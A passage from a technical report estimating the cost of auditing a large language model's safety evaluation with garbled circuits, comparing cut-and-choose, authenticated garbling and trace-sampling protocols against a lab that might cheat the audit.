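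Wang and colleagues compared their protocol with the best cut-and-choose protocols on the same kind of machines, at the same 2^-40 bound. These are the times per run in milliseconds, without the setup for oblivious transfer in the single runs:

| Method | AES | SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|
| One unchecked garbled circuit | 2.1 | 9.6 |
| Cut-and-choose, single run | 42 | 434 |
| Authenticated garbling, single run | 16.6 | 157 |
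| Cut-and-choose, batch of 1,024 runs | 6.4 | 56.4 |
| Authenticated garbling, batch of 1,024 runs | 6.7 | 84.8 |

For a single run, authenticated garbling was more than twice as fast. In a large batch, cut-and-choose was slightly faster on AES and a third faster on SHA-256. An audit with 500 questions, each with its own circuit, resembles the large batch more than the single run. But Wang and colleagues' figures are from 2017, and authenticated garbling has improved since. In *A New Paradigm for Practical Maliciously Secure Multi-Party Computation*, Wang (2018) reports a version that is about as efficient as the best semi-honest protocol after the preparation phase. That phase took most of the time in the single runs above, so the total time is still well above that of an unchecked circuit.

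Cut-and-choose also produces better evidence of cheating than the basic form of authenticated garbling. A bad check circuit, together with the lab's signature, proves to a regulator that the lab cheated. In basic authenticated garbling, the auditor finds only that a tag is wrong. Only the auditor knows the key, so the lab can claim that the auditor made it up.

An auditor facing a covert lab may also prefer cut-and-choose because the lab has to send only one circuit in full. Authenticated garbling requires the two sides to exchange more data than one plain garbled circuit does, because it needs tagged shares for every AND gate.

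## Turning a language model into a boolean circuit

Each garbled circuit in an audit contains the whole computation f, whether the audit uses one circuit or forty. Only AND gates need garbled tables, so the size of an audit depends mostly on how many AND gates it takes to produce one token.

### Multiplying by a weight

A circuit multiplies the way people do on paper. To multiply 3 by 3 (11 by 11 in binary), it first ANDs each bit of one number with each bit of the other, using four AND gates to produce two rows, 11 and 110. It then adds the rows column by column. A column of three bits a, b and c needs only one AND gate, since the digit is a ⊕ b ⊕ c and the carry is a ⊕ ((a ⊕ b) AND (a ⊕ c)). Two columns need adding here, which brings the total to six AND gates, and the result is 1001, or 9.

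For two n-bit numbers, the rows take n² AND gates, and adding them takes n − 1 additions of n bits each, for a total of 2n² − n AND gates, or 120 for 8-bit numbers. Negative numbers change this total very little, because the circuit mainly has to invert some of the row bits with NOT gates, which don't add to the count.

Each product then goes into a running sum. In the *Sable* paper, which presents a system for proving that a language model ran correctly in exact integer arithmetic, Solberg (2026) points out that 2^15 products of 8-bit numbers can add up to 2^29. With a sign, the sum needs about 30 bits, so each addition takes about 30 AND gates, bringing the total to roughly 150 per weight. Adding the products in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on, would keep most of the sums short and save about a dozen gates per weight.

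In *ABLE*, Mo and Reagen report the size of the garbled tables for a layer with 194,688 multiplications in a small image-recognition network. At 8 bits, the tables total 7.78 billion bits, which works out to about 156 AND gates per multiplication, including the additions and the activation function.

At 150 gates per weight and 17 billion weights per token, one token in the example audit takes about 2.6 × 10^12 AND gates, and all 500,000 tokens take about 1.3 × 10^18.

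A lab could reduce this by using smaller numbers. Multiplying a 4-bit weight by an 8-bit input takes 56 AND gates instead of 120. The extreme case is a weight that can only be −1 or +1. In *SOTERIA*, Aggarwal, Carlson and colleagues (2020) built networks in which the inputs to each layer are also single bits, so multiplication becomes an XOR followed by a NOT and needs no AND gates. AND gates are needed only to count the results and compare the count with zero. But the researchers had to train the networks that way from the start, and an auditor wants to test the model the lab already has.

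Software has to generate a circuit of this size. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes MPCircuits, a toolchain that uses chip-design methods to translate a program into gates and then removes as many non-XOR gates as it can. It made some test programs up to 4.2 times faster.

### Floating point, softmax and normalization

The count of 150 assumes integers. Models usually run in floating point, where a number has a fraction and an exponent, like 1.5 × 2^7, and multiplication can take fewer AND gates. A common 8-bit format has 4-bit fractions, counting the leading 1. Multiplying two of these fractions takes 28 AND gates, and adding the exponents takes a few more.

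Floating-point addition takes many more AND gates than integer addition. To add two floating-point numbers, the circuit must compare the exponents, shift the smaller number to line it up, add, find the leading 1 of the result, shift it back and round. The exponents are secret, so the shift distance can't be fixed when the circuit is built. Instead, each shift has five stages, one each for 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 places, and each stage either shifts the number by that distance or leaves it unchanged. Each stage uses one AND gate per bit. For the 24-bit fractions of 32-bit floating-point numbers, the two shifts take 240 AND gates, while an entire integer addition takes 30.

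A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, has steps between its multiplications that require other operations besides addition and multiplication. *SecDTD* (2026) lists the main ones. Softmax, which turns scores into proportions, needs exponentials and a division. Normalization, which keeps numbers in a manageable range, needs the reciprocal of a square root. GELU, a function that many models apply to each neuron's output, has no simple formula.

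Other kinds of private computation work well for additions and multiplications but poorly for these steps, so researchers often replace the steps with something easier to compute. *A Survey on Private Transformer Inference* (2024) describes systems that replace GELU with 0.125x² + 0.25x + 0.5. At x = 0 this polynomial equals 0.5, while GELU equals 0, so a lab would almost certainly have to retrain the model to use it.

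Boolean circuits don't need such replacements. Any function of 8 bits is an XOR of products of those bits, and 247 AND gates are enough to compute all the products. A table for GELU or an exponential takes at most 247 AND gates if 8 bits of input are precise enough, and at most about 65,500 if it needs 16. In a model whose layers are 5,000 numbers wide, a typical neuron uses about 15,000 weights, which take more than 2 million AND gates to process, so even the larger table adds about 3%. Softmax and normalization also take few gates compared with the multiplications around them.

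The count of 17 billion also leaves out attention, the step that compares each token with the ones before it, because attention multiplies computed values by each other rather than by weights. Attention adds a few percent for questions of 1,000 tokens, but it can take as much work as the multiplications by weights when texts are very long.

### When the data choose the experts

The example model is a mixture of experts. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a small router uses the current token to select which one or few of many sub-networks, called experts, will process it. An ordinary computer loads only the selected experts, but a boolean circuit can't do this because its wiring is fixed before it receives any data.

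The simplest way around this is to compute every expert and discard the results from those the router didn't select. The circuit then multiplies by all 400 billion weights for each token instead of 17 billion, so it has about 24 times as many AND gates.

Alternatively, the circuit can output the router's choice, so that the lab garbles only the chosen expert. But the lab then learns the choice. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *SecMoE* about the same leak in private chatbot services, where a server that sees which expert is active learns something about the user's tokens. Suppose a model has 128 experts in each of 24 layers and uses one per layer. A token's route then takes 168 bits to write down, while the token itself takes 18. The lab has the model, so it could run likely questions through it and compare the routes. An auditor with a secret test could not accept that. The lab could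 avoid learning the route by garbling and sending every expert in advance, but this would only save the auditor the work of running the unused ones.

Stacked garbling, which Heath and Kolesnikov developed for circuits with several branches, saves bandwidth but doesn't reduce either side's computation. The lab garbles each expert from its own seed and sends only the XOR of all the garbled tables, which is no longer than one expert's tables. An auditor who has the seeds of all the experts but one can garble those experts again, XOR their tables out of the stack, and run the remaining expert. The lab still has to garble every expert. The auditor isn't supposed to know which expert is the right one, so it has to try them all, and a few extra gates select the valid result.

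Stacking could also expose the lab's weights. An expert's seed gives the auditor both labels of every wire in that expert, so the auditor could read any weights the lab had fed into it. To prevent this, the weights would have to enter through additional gates that block them for unused experts, which adds one AND gate per weight bit.

Shen and colleagues instead extract the chosen expert's weights while the weights are still encrypted, then compute only that expert. They use homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, and assume both parties are semi-honest. In their tests, a model 63 times larger took only 15.2 times as long.

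The idea carries over well to garbled circuits. All the experts have the same shape and differ only in their weights, so the circuit can AND each weight bit with a bit that is 1 for the chosen expert and 0 for the others, then XOR the results. Selecting takes 8 AND gates per weight instead of 150, or 3.2 trillion per token for all 400 billion weights. With the multiplications, the total is 5.8 trillion, a little over twice the minimum.

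| Method | AND gates to garble per token | AND gates to send per token | Does the lab learn the route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute every expert | 60 trillion | 60 trillion | No |
| Reveal the route | 2.6 trillion | 2.6 trillion | Yes |
| Stacked garbling | over 60 trillion | about 6 trillion | No |
| Select the weights, then compute | 5.8 trillion | 5.8 trillion | No |

### Sampling, stopping and tools

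Once the model has scored every token in its vocabulary, it has to pick one. Always picking the highest-scoring token takes about 13 million AND gates for a vocabulary of 262,000, a tiny fraction of the total.

Most models choose each token partly at random, so the circuit also needs random bits that neither side controls. In Solberg's system, the client supplies a value that helps determine the seed. In a garbled circuit, each side can enter a random string and the circuit can XOR them, which requires no garbled tables. The result is random as long as one side chose its string honestly. The lab then can't retry a question until it gets a safe answer, because the circuit takes only one seed.

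The chosen token becomes the next input, and the circuit has to fetch the row of numbers that represents it. A computer can look this row up directly in a table, but the circuit has to go through all 262,000 rows to hide which one it took. If each row has 5,000 numbers of 8 bits, that is about 10 billion AND gates per token, or 0.4% of the total.

Answer length causes more trouble. A model writes until it produces a stop token, but a circuit has no loops, so it must be long enough for the longest answer the two sides allow. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) cites usage data that put the average response at about 600 tokens. If the agreed maximum were 6,000, about nine-tenths of the part of the circuit that generates the answer would compute unneeded tokens for an average response. Response length varies even more for models that reason at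 length before answering.

To avoid this waste, the circuit could output one more bit after each token, showing the auditor whether the answer is finished, and the lab could send the next piece only if the answer is unfinished. The auditor will see the answer anyway, so it learns nothing extra. But the lab learns how long each answer is, and since refusals are usually short, it could guess its own score. The two sides could compromise by stopping only at fixed points, such as every 500 tokens.

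The stopping rule also has to be part of f. Otherwise a lab could cut off an answer just before the dangerous part. Solberg observes that FlashProve, a proof system from Anthropic, has this gap because it accepts a cut-off answer as a valid shorter one.

Many evaluations now test agents, which are models that run code, search the web or use other tools. The tool is outside the circuit, so the circuit has to output each request and take in the reply after somebody carries it out. If the lab runs the tool, it sees part of the test. If the auditor runs it, the lab sees only when the requests happen, and the auditor enters each reply by oblivious transfer, as it does each question. The auditor must give the same reply to every kept circuit, which is difficult if the tool's state changes with each request. It must also check circuits long enough for the largest number of requests the agent may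 make. Garbling the tool as well would mean simulating a computer gate by gate, which might be possible for a calculator but not for a web browser.

### Hiding the architecture

A lab that wants to hide its architecture as well as its weights would need a universal circuit, which simulates another circuit from a secret description. Leslie Valiant showed how to build one in 1976, and the best later versions need about 3n × log₂ n AND gates to simulate any circuit of n gates. XOR gates, which could be ignored in the plain circuit, count toward n here because the universal circuit has to hide which gates are which. With roughly 350 XOR gates and 150 AND gates for each weight, one token takes about 8.5 trillion gates. The logarithm is 43, so the universal circuit has about 1.1 × 10^15 AND gates per token, more than 400 times as many as the plain one.

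A universal circuit would hide more than a lab needs to hide. Competitors already know the model is a transformer, so the lab mostly wants to hide the number of layers, their width and a few design choices. The lab and the auditor could agree on a large standard transformer, and the lab could fill the parts it doesn't use with zeros. If the standard were twice as wide as the real model, the circuit would be about four times larger. The auditor would still have an agreed f to check, whereas with a universal circuit the lab could write "refuse everything" into the secret description it feeds in. But padding hides only sizes, so it can't conceal a new kind of layer.

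### The model in the circuit and the model on the chips

The circuit computes with integers, or with other arithmetic that both sides have specified exactly. The lab's real runs use graphics chips, which round after many additions, so the order of the additions affects the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right gives 100, because 100.4 rounds down both times. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

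The order in which a chip adds numbers depends on the software and on how many requests the chip handles at once (the batch size). Cankaya tested several model families on Nvidia chips and found that the results were identical to the last bit if the chip type, software, number format, division of work between chips and batch size stayed the same. The content of the other requests in the batch made no difference. Only some routines for unpacking integer weights were truly random, because they add numbers in whatever order the numbers are ready.

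A lab can get reproducible results in two ways. It can use software that adds numbers in the same order at any batch size. Cankaya reports that an early version from Thinking Machines Lab lost about 20% of throughput, while DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for the version behind its V4 models. Or the lab can keep its existing software and record just one extra number, the batch size, for each pass through the model. Cankaya used this second method and wrote a program that reproduces the chips' arithmetic on an ordinary processor. For the blocks of a small model, Qwen3-4B, the program's results matched the chips' on every bit Cankaya compared.

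An auditor who has the weights could use such a program to repeat the lab's run exactly. An auditor without them would need a circuit that does the same arithmetic. Nvidia's A100 chip aligns eight products at a time in a 26-bit window, drops the bits that don't fit, and adds the rest as integers. Shifting each product into place would take about 130 AND gates, and finding the largest exponent would take some more, so each weight would need around 300 gates instead of 150.

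Exponentials are harder to copy. The chip computes them with its own built-in approximation, and Cankaya reproduced this by recording the chip's output for every possible 32-bit input in a table. A circuit that used the table directly would need about four billion AND gates for each exponential, so someone would first have to find a compact formula that gives the same results.

The practical choice is therefore an integer version of the model, which differs slightly from the one the lab serves. On Wikipedia text, Solberg found that the integer version and the 16-bit original agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions, and that the integer version's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 8.3% higher. For FlashProve's integer model, the mismatch was 6.8% on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. At the rate Solberg found, the two versions' answers to the same question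 would usually diverge within the first dozen tokens. Text that a model writes itself is more predictable than an encyclopedia, so the rate for its answers is probably lower.

Rounding changes a model's scores less than its wording. Solberg's integer versions of two Qwen3 models stayed within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and within 1.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In the example audit, 1.7 points would be eight or nine of the 500 questions. That may not matter if the model refused 480 of them, but it could change the result if the pass mark were 475. Rounding may also affect refusals differently from answers to arithmetic problems, so the lab and the auditor would have to compare the two versions on questions like those in the test.

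The commitment c would then have to cover the integer weights. A fixed program can convert the original weights to integers, but an auditor who has seen neither set can't confirm that the lab ran that program. The cleanest solution is for the lab to serve the integer model to its customers too, as Solberg's approach requires, and accept the small loss of quality.

### Garbling numbers instead of bits

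Most of the 150 gates are needed because a boolean circuit breaks each number into bits. Arithmetic garbling avoids this by using wire labels that represent whole numbers. *Dash* (Sander, Berndt and colleagues, 2025) uses arithmetic garbling to run image-recognition networks much faster than earlier garbling systems.

Free XOR can be extended from bits to remainders modulo a prime p. The garbler picks a random L for each wire and one random R for the whole circuit, and the label for a value a is L + aR modulo p. Suppose p = 5, R = 2, and two wires have L = 3 and L = 1. The label for 4 on the first wire is 3 + 4×2 = 11, which is 1 modulo 5. The label for 2 on the second is 1 + 2×2 = 5, which is 0 modulo 5. The evaluator adds these labels and gets 1. The output wire has L = 3 + 1 = 4, so its label for 1 is 4 + 1×2 = 6, which is also 1 modulo 5. This is the correct result, because the values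 4 and 2 add up to 1 modulo 5. The evaluator has added two secret numbers without a garbled table. Real labels are lists of such remainders, long enough that nobody can guess them.

Dividing by 5 leaves only five possible remainders, too few to identify a large number, so Dash represents each number by its remainders for several primes. With 2, 3 and 5, the number 14 becomes (0, 2, 4), and no other number below 30 has the same remainders. Addition and multiplication work separately on each remainder.

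Multiplying by a known constant is also free, since the circuit evaluator can multiply the label by it. Operations that depend on a number's size are difficult, because you can't tell directly from the remainders which of two numbers is larger. Dash needs gadgets to compare numbers and to scale them down after each layer, whereas a boolean circuit can divide by a power of two by ignoring a few wires.

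Maurer, Sander and Eisenbarth (2025), in *ReDASH*, made the scaling more flexible and sped up the rest. Their improvements made the larger of two networks 33 times faster on an ordinary processor, with security only against semi-honest parties. These are the times in seconds to run one garbled network on one picture, not counting the time to garble it:

| Network | Earlier arithmetic garbling | Dash, processor | Dash, graphics chip | ReDASH, processor |
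|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, handwritten digits | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 | – |
| Model f, small colour pictures | 97 | 10.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Model F, small colour pictures | – | 24.0 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

The biggest saving isn't available in an audit. Multiplication is free in Dash because the weights are public constants, which both the garbler and the circuit evaluator must know. Sander and colleagues say that their standard scheme doesn't protect the model. Reversing the roles doesn't help, because the auditor would have to know the weights in either role.

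Multiplying two secret numbers requires garbled tables. By Mo and Reagen's formula, each prime p takes 2p − 1 ciphertexts. The eight primes from 5 to 29 are enough to hold a language model's 30-bit sums, and together they need 240 ciphertexts per multiplication. The boolean version has 150 AND gates with two ciphertexts each, or 300 ciphertexts in total. Arithmetic garbling would therefore reduce the traffic by about a fifth.

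Mixed garbling uses numbers for the sums and bits for everything else. In Mo and Reagen's test layer, at 8 bits, it reduced the size of the garbled tables by 54% but took 76% longer to garble. At 32 bits, it reduced the size of the tables by 74% and the garbling time by half. The extra time at 8 bits came from converting numbers to bits, which is slow. Each sum in that layer has only nine products over which to spread the conversion time. A sum in a language model has thousands, so the conversions would hardly matter.

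Arithmetic garbling could, in theory, improve further. *Breaking the 1/λ-Rate Barrier for Arithmetic Garbling* (2025) describes the first scheme for arithmetic on remainders in which the table size per bit of output grows more slowly than the label length. The scheme relies on an assumption from public-key cryptography, so it would probably need slow operations at each gate.

All these experiments use tiny networks. Dash's test networks each have fewer than half a million weights. Model F takes about 50 million multiplications per picture, while one token in the example audit takes over 300 times as many, with weights that have to stay secret. Experiments with boolean garbling of complete networks are similarly small, and *Comparison of Fully Homomorphic Encryption and Garbled Circuit Techniques* (2025) used a network with two layers. Dash's networks also consist of little more than multiplications,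 additions and comparisons, with no softmax, normalization or router.

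## What the example audit would cost

Two formulas give most of the cost of auditing with garbled circuits:

- data sent = AND gates × bytes per gate × kept circuits
- computation = AND gates × all copies × passes per copy

A pass means garbling or running one copy once. A check circuit takes two passes, because the lab garbles it and the auditor garbles it again. A kept circuit takes three, because the lab garbles it twice and the auditor runs it once. The lab can't store exabytes of garbled tables while it waits for the coin toss, so it keeps only the seed and garbles the copy again to send it.

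### From one token to 500,000

One token takes 2.6 × 10^12 AND gates. At 32 bytes per gate, the garbled tables for one token fill about 80 terabytes in each copy of the circuit. The tables for all 500,000 tokens fill 41 exabytes per copy, so the 20 kept copies total 820 exabytes. Checking the weights against the published commitment adds 90 petabytes, or about 0.01%.

The formula for data is exact, but the one for computation is only approximate. *Think Locally Before Computing Jointly* (2026), which shrinks garbled circuits by having each party do more of the work alone beforehand, reports that each AND gate removed saves exactly 32 bytes. But removing 6% of the AND gates from a circuit for floating-point addition made it 2% slower to run.

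*BABE* (Garg, Kolonelos and colleagues, 2026) reports timings that can be used to estimate the audit's computing time. They are for a large circuit that checks zero-knowledge proofs for Bitcoin, with 2.7 billion AND gates and about 43 gigabytes of tables. One processor core takes 354 seconds to garble the circuit and 352 to run it, which is about 7.6 million AND gates a second for each task. The circuit uses 16-byte gates, which need half as much hashing as 32-byte gates, so the audit would probably run a little slower. Even at this speed, one pass over the example run would take 5,300 core-years, and an audit with 40 copies, which needs 100 passes, would take 530,000.

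Sending the example audit's 820 exabytes would cost about $16 billion at $0.02 per gigabyte, the Amazon data-transfer rate used in *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026). The computation would add only $230 million if a core-hour costs five cents. *Beyond Latency* priced private inference, which means running a model on inputs that the model's owner can't see, and found that the volume of data also accounted for most of the cost of the interactive protocols it tested.

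The fastest network they considered carries 50 gigabytes a second, about as much as the fastest dedicated link Amazon sells. At that speed, transferring the data for one token in one copy would take 27 minutes, and transferring the data for the whole audit would take more than 500 years.

### How the total changes with the protocol

These are the totals for the main versions of the audit, at the same prices:

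| Version | Circuits sent in full | Data | Transfer | Core-years | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious lab, 40 copies | 20 | 820 exabytes | $16 billion | 530,000 | $230 million |
| Malicious lab, 181 copies | 7 | 290 exabytes | $5.7 billion | 2 million | $860 million |
| Malicious lab, batch of 512 questions, 10 copies each | 5 per question | 210 exabytes | $4.2 billion | 140,000 | $60 million |
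| Covert lab, 100 copies | 1 | 41 exabytes | $820 million | 1.1 million | $470 million |
| Covert lab, 10 copies | 1 | 41 exabytes | $820 million | 110,000 | $49 million |
| Auditor garbles, then reveals the questions | 1 | 32 exabytes | $640 million | 16,000 | $7 million |

Going from 40 copies to 181 almost quadruples the computation but still saves about $10 billion. Keeping even fewer copies eventually becomes impractical, as the Bitcoin circuit shows. Garg and colleagues estimate that setting up that circuit takes 3 hours 24 minutes on a 16-thread processor with 181 copies, of which 7 are kept. Keeping only 4 would take 2,268 copies and 41 hours.

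Prices also change which protocol is best against a covert lab. For a 99% chance of catching the lab, the simple version with 100 copies would cost $1.3 billion, while Lindell's version with 8 copies would cost $3.3 billion because it sends about four circuits in full.

All these totals assume that the circuit computes only the experts the model selects, and that selecting them costs nothing. If the circuit computed every expert, the data and the computation would both grow about 24-fold, and the 40-copy audit would send 19,000 exabytes and cost $380 billion. The cheapest way to hide the route from the lab is to extract the chosen expert's weights first, which would bring the same audit to 1,800 exabytes and $37 billion.

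### Five bits per AND gate

Compressing the garbled tables would reduce the audit's main expense, which is data. In *BitGC*, Liu, Wang and colleagues use homomorphic encryption to cut the traffic to one bit per gate. The garbler sends an encrypted seed, which the circuit evaluator expands into encryptions of a long string of random-looking bits. The garbler then sends only one bit per gate to join them into a working circuit.

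Both sides have to compute on encrypted data at every gate, which is slower than the few fast hashes an ordinary garbled circuit needs. *BitGC Made (More) Efficient* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) speeds this up. Its fastest scheme sends nothing for XOR gates and 5 bits for each AND gate, about a fiftieth of the usual 32 bytes. It garbles a circuit for AES encryption into 4 kilobytes in 2 minutes on one core.

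Four kilobytes at 5 bits per gate is about 6,400 AND gates, so each gate takes about 19 milliseconds. At that rate, the tables for one token in the example audit would fill only 1.6 terabytes but take about 1,500 core-years to garble, compared with about four core-days using ordinary half gates. Garbling the whole run once at 5 bits per gate would take about 760 million core-years.

At five cents per core-hour, the lab would spend about $660,000 per token on computing to save $1,600 in data transfer. The scheme would have to become about 400 times faster to break even, and faster still with cut-and-choose, where the two sides process each copy two or three times. Hardware trends help a little, since Huang and colleagues expect computing power to keep growing faster than long-distance network capacity.

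### Measured costs of private inference

Published experiments run much smaller models, and nearly all of them assume that both sides follow the protocol. *Comparison of Fully Homomorphic Encryption and Garbled Circuit Techniques* measured garbled circuits and homomorphic encryption on the same two-layer network with three inputs. Both parties ran on one machine, so the times include almost no network delay:

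| | Garbled circuit | Homomorphic encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown compared with the unprotected network | 161 times | over 20,000 times |
| Data exchanged | 3.76 MiB | 151.5 MiB |
| Rounds of messages | 7 | 1 |
| Peak memory on the model owner's side | 11 MB | 1,054 MB |
| Largest error in the output | 23% | 122% |

The large errors come mostly from replacing the network's activation functions with simple polynomials.

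For a single question, the garbled circuit is better on everything except the number of rounds. But the model owner has to garble and send a new circuit for every input. With homomorphic encryption, almost all the traffic is reusable keys, so each further question takes only about 1 MiB. By those figures, homomorphic encryption sends less data in total after about 55 questions, and the example audit has 500.

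For language models, most researchers combine several techniques. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems published since 2022. The largest ordinary (dense) model that any of them ran under full cryptographic protection has 13 billion weights, a record that has stood since 2024. Das and colleagues then extrapolated the published costs of four systems to a model with 70 billion weights:

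| System | Time per token | Data per token | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | about 2 minutes | 58 gigabytes | a trusted dealer also supplies 1.4 terabytes of keys |
| PUMA | 27 minutes | 21 gigabytes | three servers that don't collude |
| BumbleBee | 2.3 hours | 18 gigabytes | two parties |
| NEXUS | 7.6 minutes | – | 32 queries at once; about 4 hours for one |

An unprotected model of that size produces a token in tens of milliseconds, so the overhead is three to five orders of magnitude. The projections are rough, but the orders of magnitude stayed the same when Das and colleagues varied their assumptions about how the overhead grows.

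A garbled circuit for the same 70-billion-weight model would need about 340 terabytes per token, at least 5,000 times as much as these systems exchange while they run. These systems send less because they don't garble the multiplications. They use homomorphic encryption or secret sharing (splitting each number into random-looking parts held by different parties), and their traffic depends mostly on the numbers that pass between layers. At BumbleBee's rate, 500,000 tokens would require 9 petabytes of traffic, costing about $180,000. If 500 pairs of machines each handled one question of 1,000 tokens, they would finish in just over three months.

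But all four systems assume semi-honest parties, so a lab could swap in a more cautious model without being detected. The answers would be private but unverified. Of the 62 systems, 55 make this assumption and only four defend against a malicious party. Das and colleagues couldn't tell which adversary the other three assume.

Even under this assumption, private inference is slow on models much smaller than frontier ones. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Comet* that two models with about 7 billion weights took more than an hour to generate 16 tokens over a 5-gigabit link, with communication taking up over 90% of that time. Their system runs about twice as fast because it predicts which neurons will output zero and skips them. It relies on semi-honest servers and a trusted third party, and it reveals how many neurons it skips. A boolean circuit can't skip neurons this way because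 its wiring is fixed.

### Which costs could fall

Several changes could reduce the cost. Authenticated garbling, or letting the auditor garble, reduces the number of kept circuits from 20 to one, although authenticated garbling needs extra traffic. Using 4-bit weights instead of 8-bit ones would cut the AND gates per weight from 150 to about 86. Mixed garbling might halve the tables, as it did in Mo and Reagen's 8-bit test. Even if these savings multiplied, which is optimistic, the data would shrink from 820 exabytes to about 11, and transferring it would still cost $220 million.

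Bitcoin developers have achieved much larger reductions. Alpen Labs, a company working on garbled circuits for Bitcoin, says recent designs made the circuits for checking proofs more than 1,000 times smaller by using arithmetic directly instead of bits. *BABE*, one of these designs, needs 22 megabytes where the boolean version needs about 43 gigabytes. But those proofs use 254-bit numbers, and multiplying two of them the schoolbook way takes about 129,000 AND gates. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes 120, so the same approach would save far less for a language model.

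*Think Locally Before Computing Jointly* proposes moving work out of the circuit, but this has limited use here too. The most obvious candidate is the SHA-256 check, since the lab could hash its weights on its own, but the auditor would then have to trust the lab's result.

The largest saving might come from putting the auditor's computers next to the lab's, so that a cable could connect them with no charge per gigabyte. Huang and colleagues warn that putting all the servers of a private-inference system in one place makes it harder to believe that their operators are independent. An auditor with computers at the lab would worry that the lab could tamper with them, so both sides might prefer a neutral data centre.

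The method can use each garbled table only once, so traffic grows with every multiplication for every token, even though the weights never change. Ordinary garbling also has to send encrypted labels, so even slicing the labels saves only about a fifth of the data. BitGC avoids sending encrypted labels, but this makes each gate far slower.

### The largest model that an audit could cover

Suppose the auditor has $1 million and wants to run the same 500 questions against a malicious lab, checking all the copies in one batch. Each weight that the model uses for every token then costs about 25 cents, so the money covers a model with about 4 million weights. That is the size of BERT-Tiny, the smallest language model that Huang and colleagues tested. Against a covert lab, with 10 copies and one kept, the limit rises to about 20 million weights. If the auditor garbles the circuit and reveals the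 questions afterwards, the limit is about 26 million.

With both sides in one building and no charge for moving data, the same budget would cover an audit of BERT-Base, a 2018 model with 110 million weights. The computing for a batched audit would cost just under $400,000. The two sides would also have to move 1.4 exabytes, which takes about ten months over one 50-gigabyte-a-second link, or about one month over ten such links. BERT-Base is probably close to the largest model that anyone can afford to audit this way today, and the example model has about 3,600 times as many weights.

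Asking fewer questions lowers the cost only so far, because the lab must still prove that it used the committed weights. With 20 kept circuits, sending the SHA-256 check for the 400-billion-weight model costs $1.8 million, so the budget would run out before the first token. Against a covert lab, with one circuit kept out of ten, the check costs about $90,000 and each token about $1,700. The remaining money would pay for roughly 500 tokens, or half of one question.

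## Opening random parts of the evaluation run itself

Almost all the cost of the example audit comes from garbling the model's multiplications. Several researchers have proposed dropping the garbled circuit and keeping the rest of cut-and-choose, in which the lab commits first and the auditor then opens a random sample. The lab would run the model normally on its own chips, and the auditor would check random pieces of that run.

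The lab has to see the questions to do this, so the method suits a published benchmark or a test the auditor is willing to use only once.

### Fixing the run before the draw

A model's trace is the full record of the numbers it computes on the way from a question to an answer. The audit would run like this:

1. The lab publishes a commitment to its weights.
2. The auditor sends the questions. The lab runs the model, saves the trace, and returns the answers with a Merkle root of the trace.
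3. The auditor draws some pieces of the trace at random. A piece might be a whole answer, one layer of one answer, or a single neuron.
4. The lab opens those pieces, and the auditor checks that the committed weights produce each one from the numbers before it.

Committing to a trace takes little time. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) committed to 192 tables of intermediate values from Llama-2-7B, each with 64 rows of 4,096 numbers, in 5.8 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card. If each row belongs to one token, committing to the trace for 500,000 tokens would take about 45 seconds at that rate, and somewhat longer for the larger model in the example audit.

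As in cut-and-choose, the auditor has to choose which parts to open at random after the lab has committed. If the auditor always checked the same layers, a lab that knew this could put its changes in the others, as *TensorCommitments* (2026) explains. *VeriLLM* (2025), a system for checking models that run on many strangers' computers, makes the random choice only after everyone has posted their commitments.

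Some systems save a round of messages by computing the draw from a hash of the lab's own commitment. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) shows how a lab could exploit this. The lab forges part of the trace, works out which pieces the auditor would open, and tries a slightly different forgery if they include a forged piece. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. The auditor can prevent this by taking part in the draw and accepting only one commitment per run. It also has to count a refusal to open as a failed audit, or the lab could claim a crash whenever the draw selected a forged piece.

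### One forged answer in 500

All 40 garbled copies compute the same answer to the same question, so one good copy among those kept is enough to protect the result.

An honest answer to one question can't correct a forged answer to another, so the lab can forge just one of the 500 answers. If the auditor opens 50 of them at random, it has a 10% chance of finding the forged one.

The general formula comes from counting. Suppose the lab forges k of N answers and the auditor opens m. There are C(N, m) possible samples, and C(N − k, m) of them contain no forged answer, so the auditor catches the lab with probability

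1 − C(N − k, m) / C(N, m).

For one forged answer this is m/N. For the 500 questions in the example audit, the formula gives:

| Forged answers | Caught if 50 are opened | Caught if 250 are opened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 19% | 75% |
| 5 | 41% | 97% |
| 10 | 65% | 99.9% |
| 25 | 93% | over 99.99% |
| 50 | 99.6% | over 99.99% |

The auditor must open 475 of the 500 to have a 95% chance of finding a single forged answer. It must open all 500 to meet the example audit's bound of 2^-40, because opening 499 would still leave the lab a 1 in 500 chance of escaping detection.

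Committing to several copies of each trace wouldn't help, because the lab supplies the answer in a trace and can forge every copy in the same way. Copies help with garbled circuits because the auditor runs the kept circuits itself, so one good copy gives it the true answer.

Sampling therefore works for checking an average score. Suppose the model refused 455 of 500 questions and the lab reports 480, raising the score by five points. The lab has to forge 25 answers, and an auditor who opens 50 answers has a 93% chance of finding at least one forgery. Opening 327 would bring the lab's chance of escaping detection below 2^-40. Sampling works less well when the true score is just below a pass mark. If the mark is 475 and the model refused 470, the lab needs to forge only five answers to pass, and opening 50 catches it only 41% of the time.

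Sampling is a poor choice when a single answer matters. An auditor may want to know whether the model ever gives working instructions for a nerve agent. If it does so once in 500 questions, the lab needs to forge only that answer.

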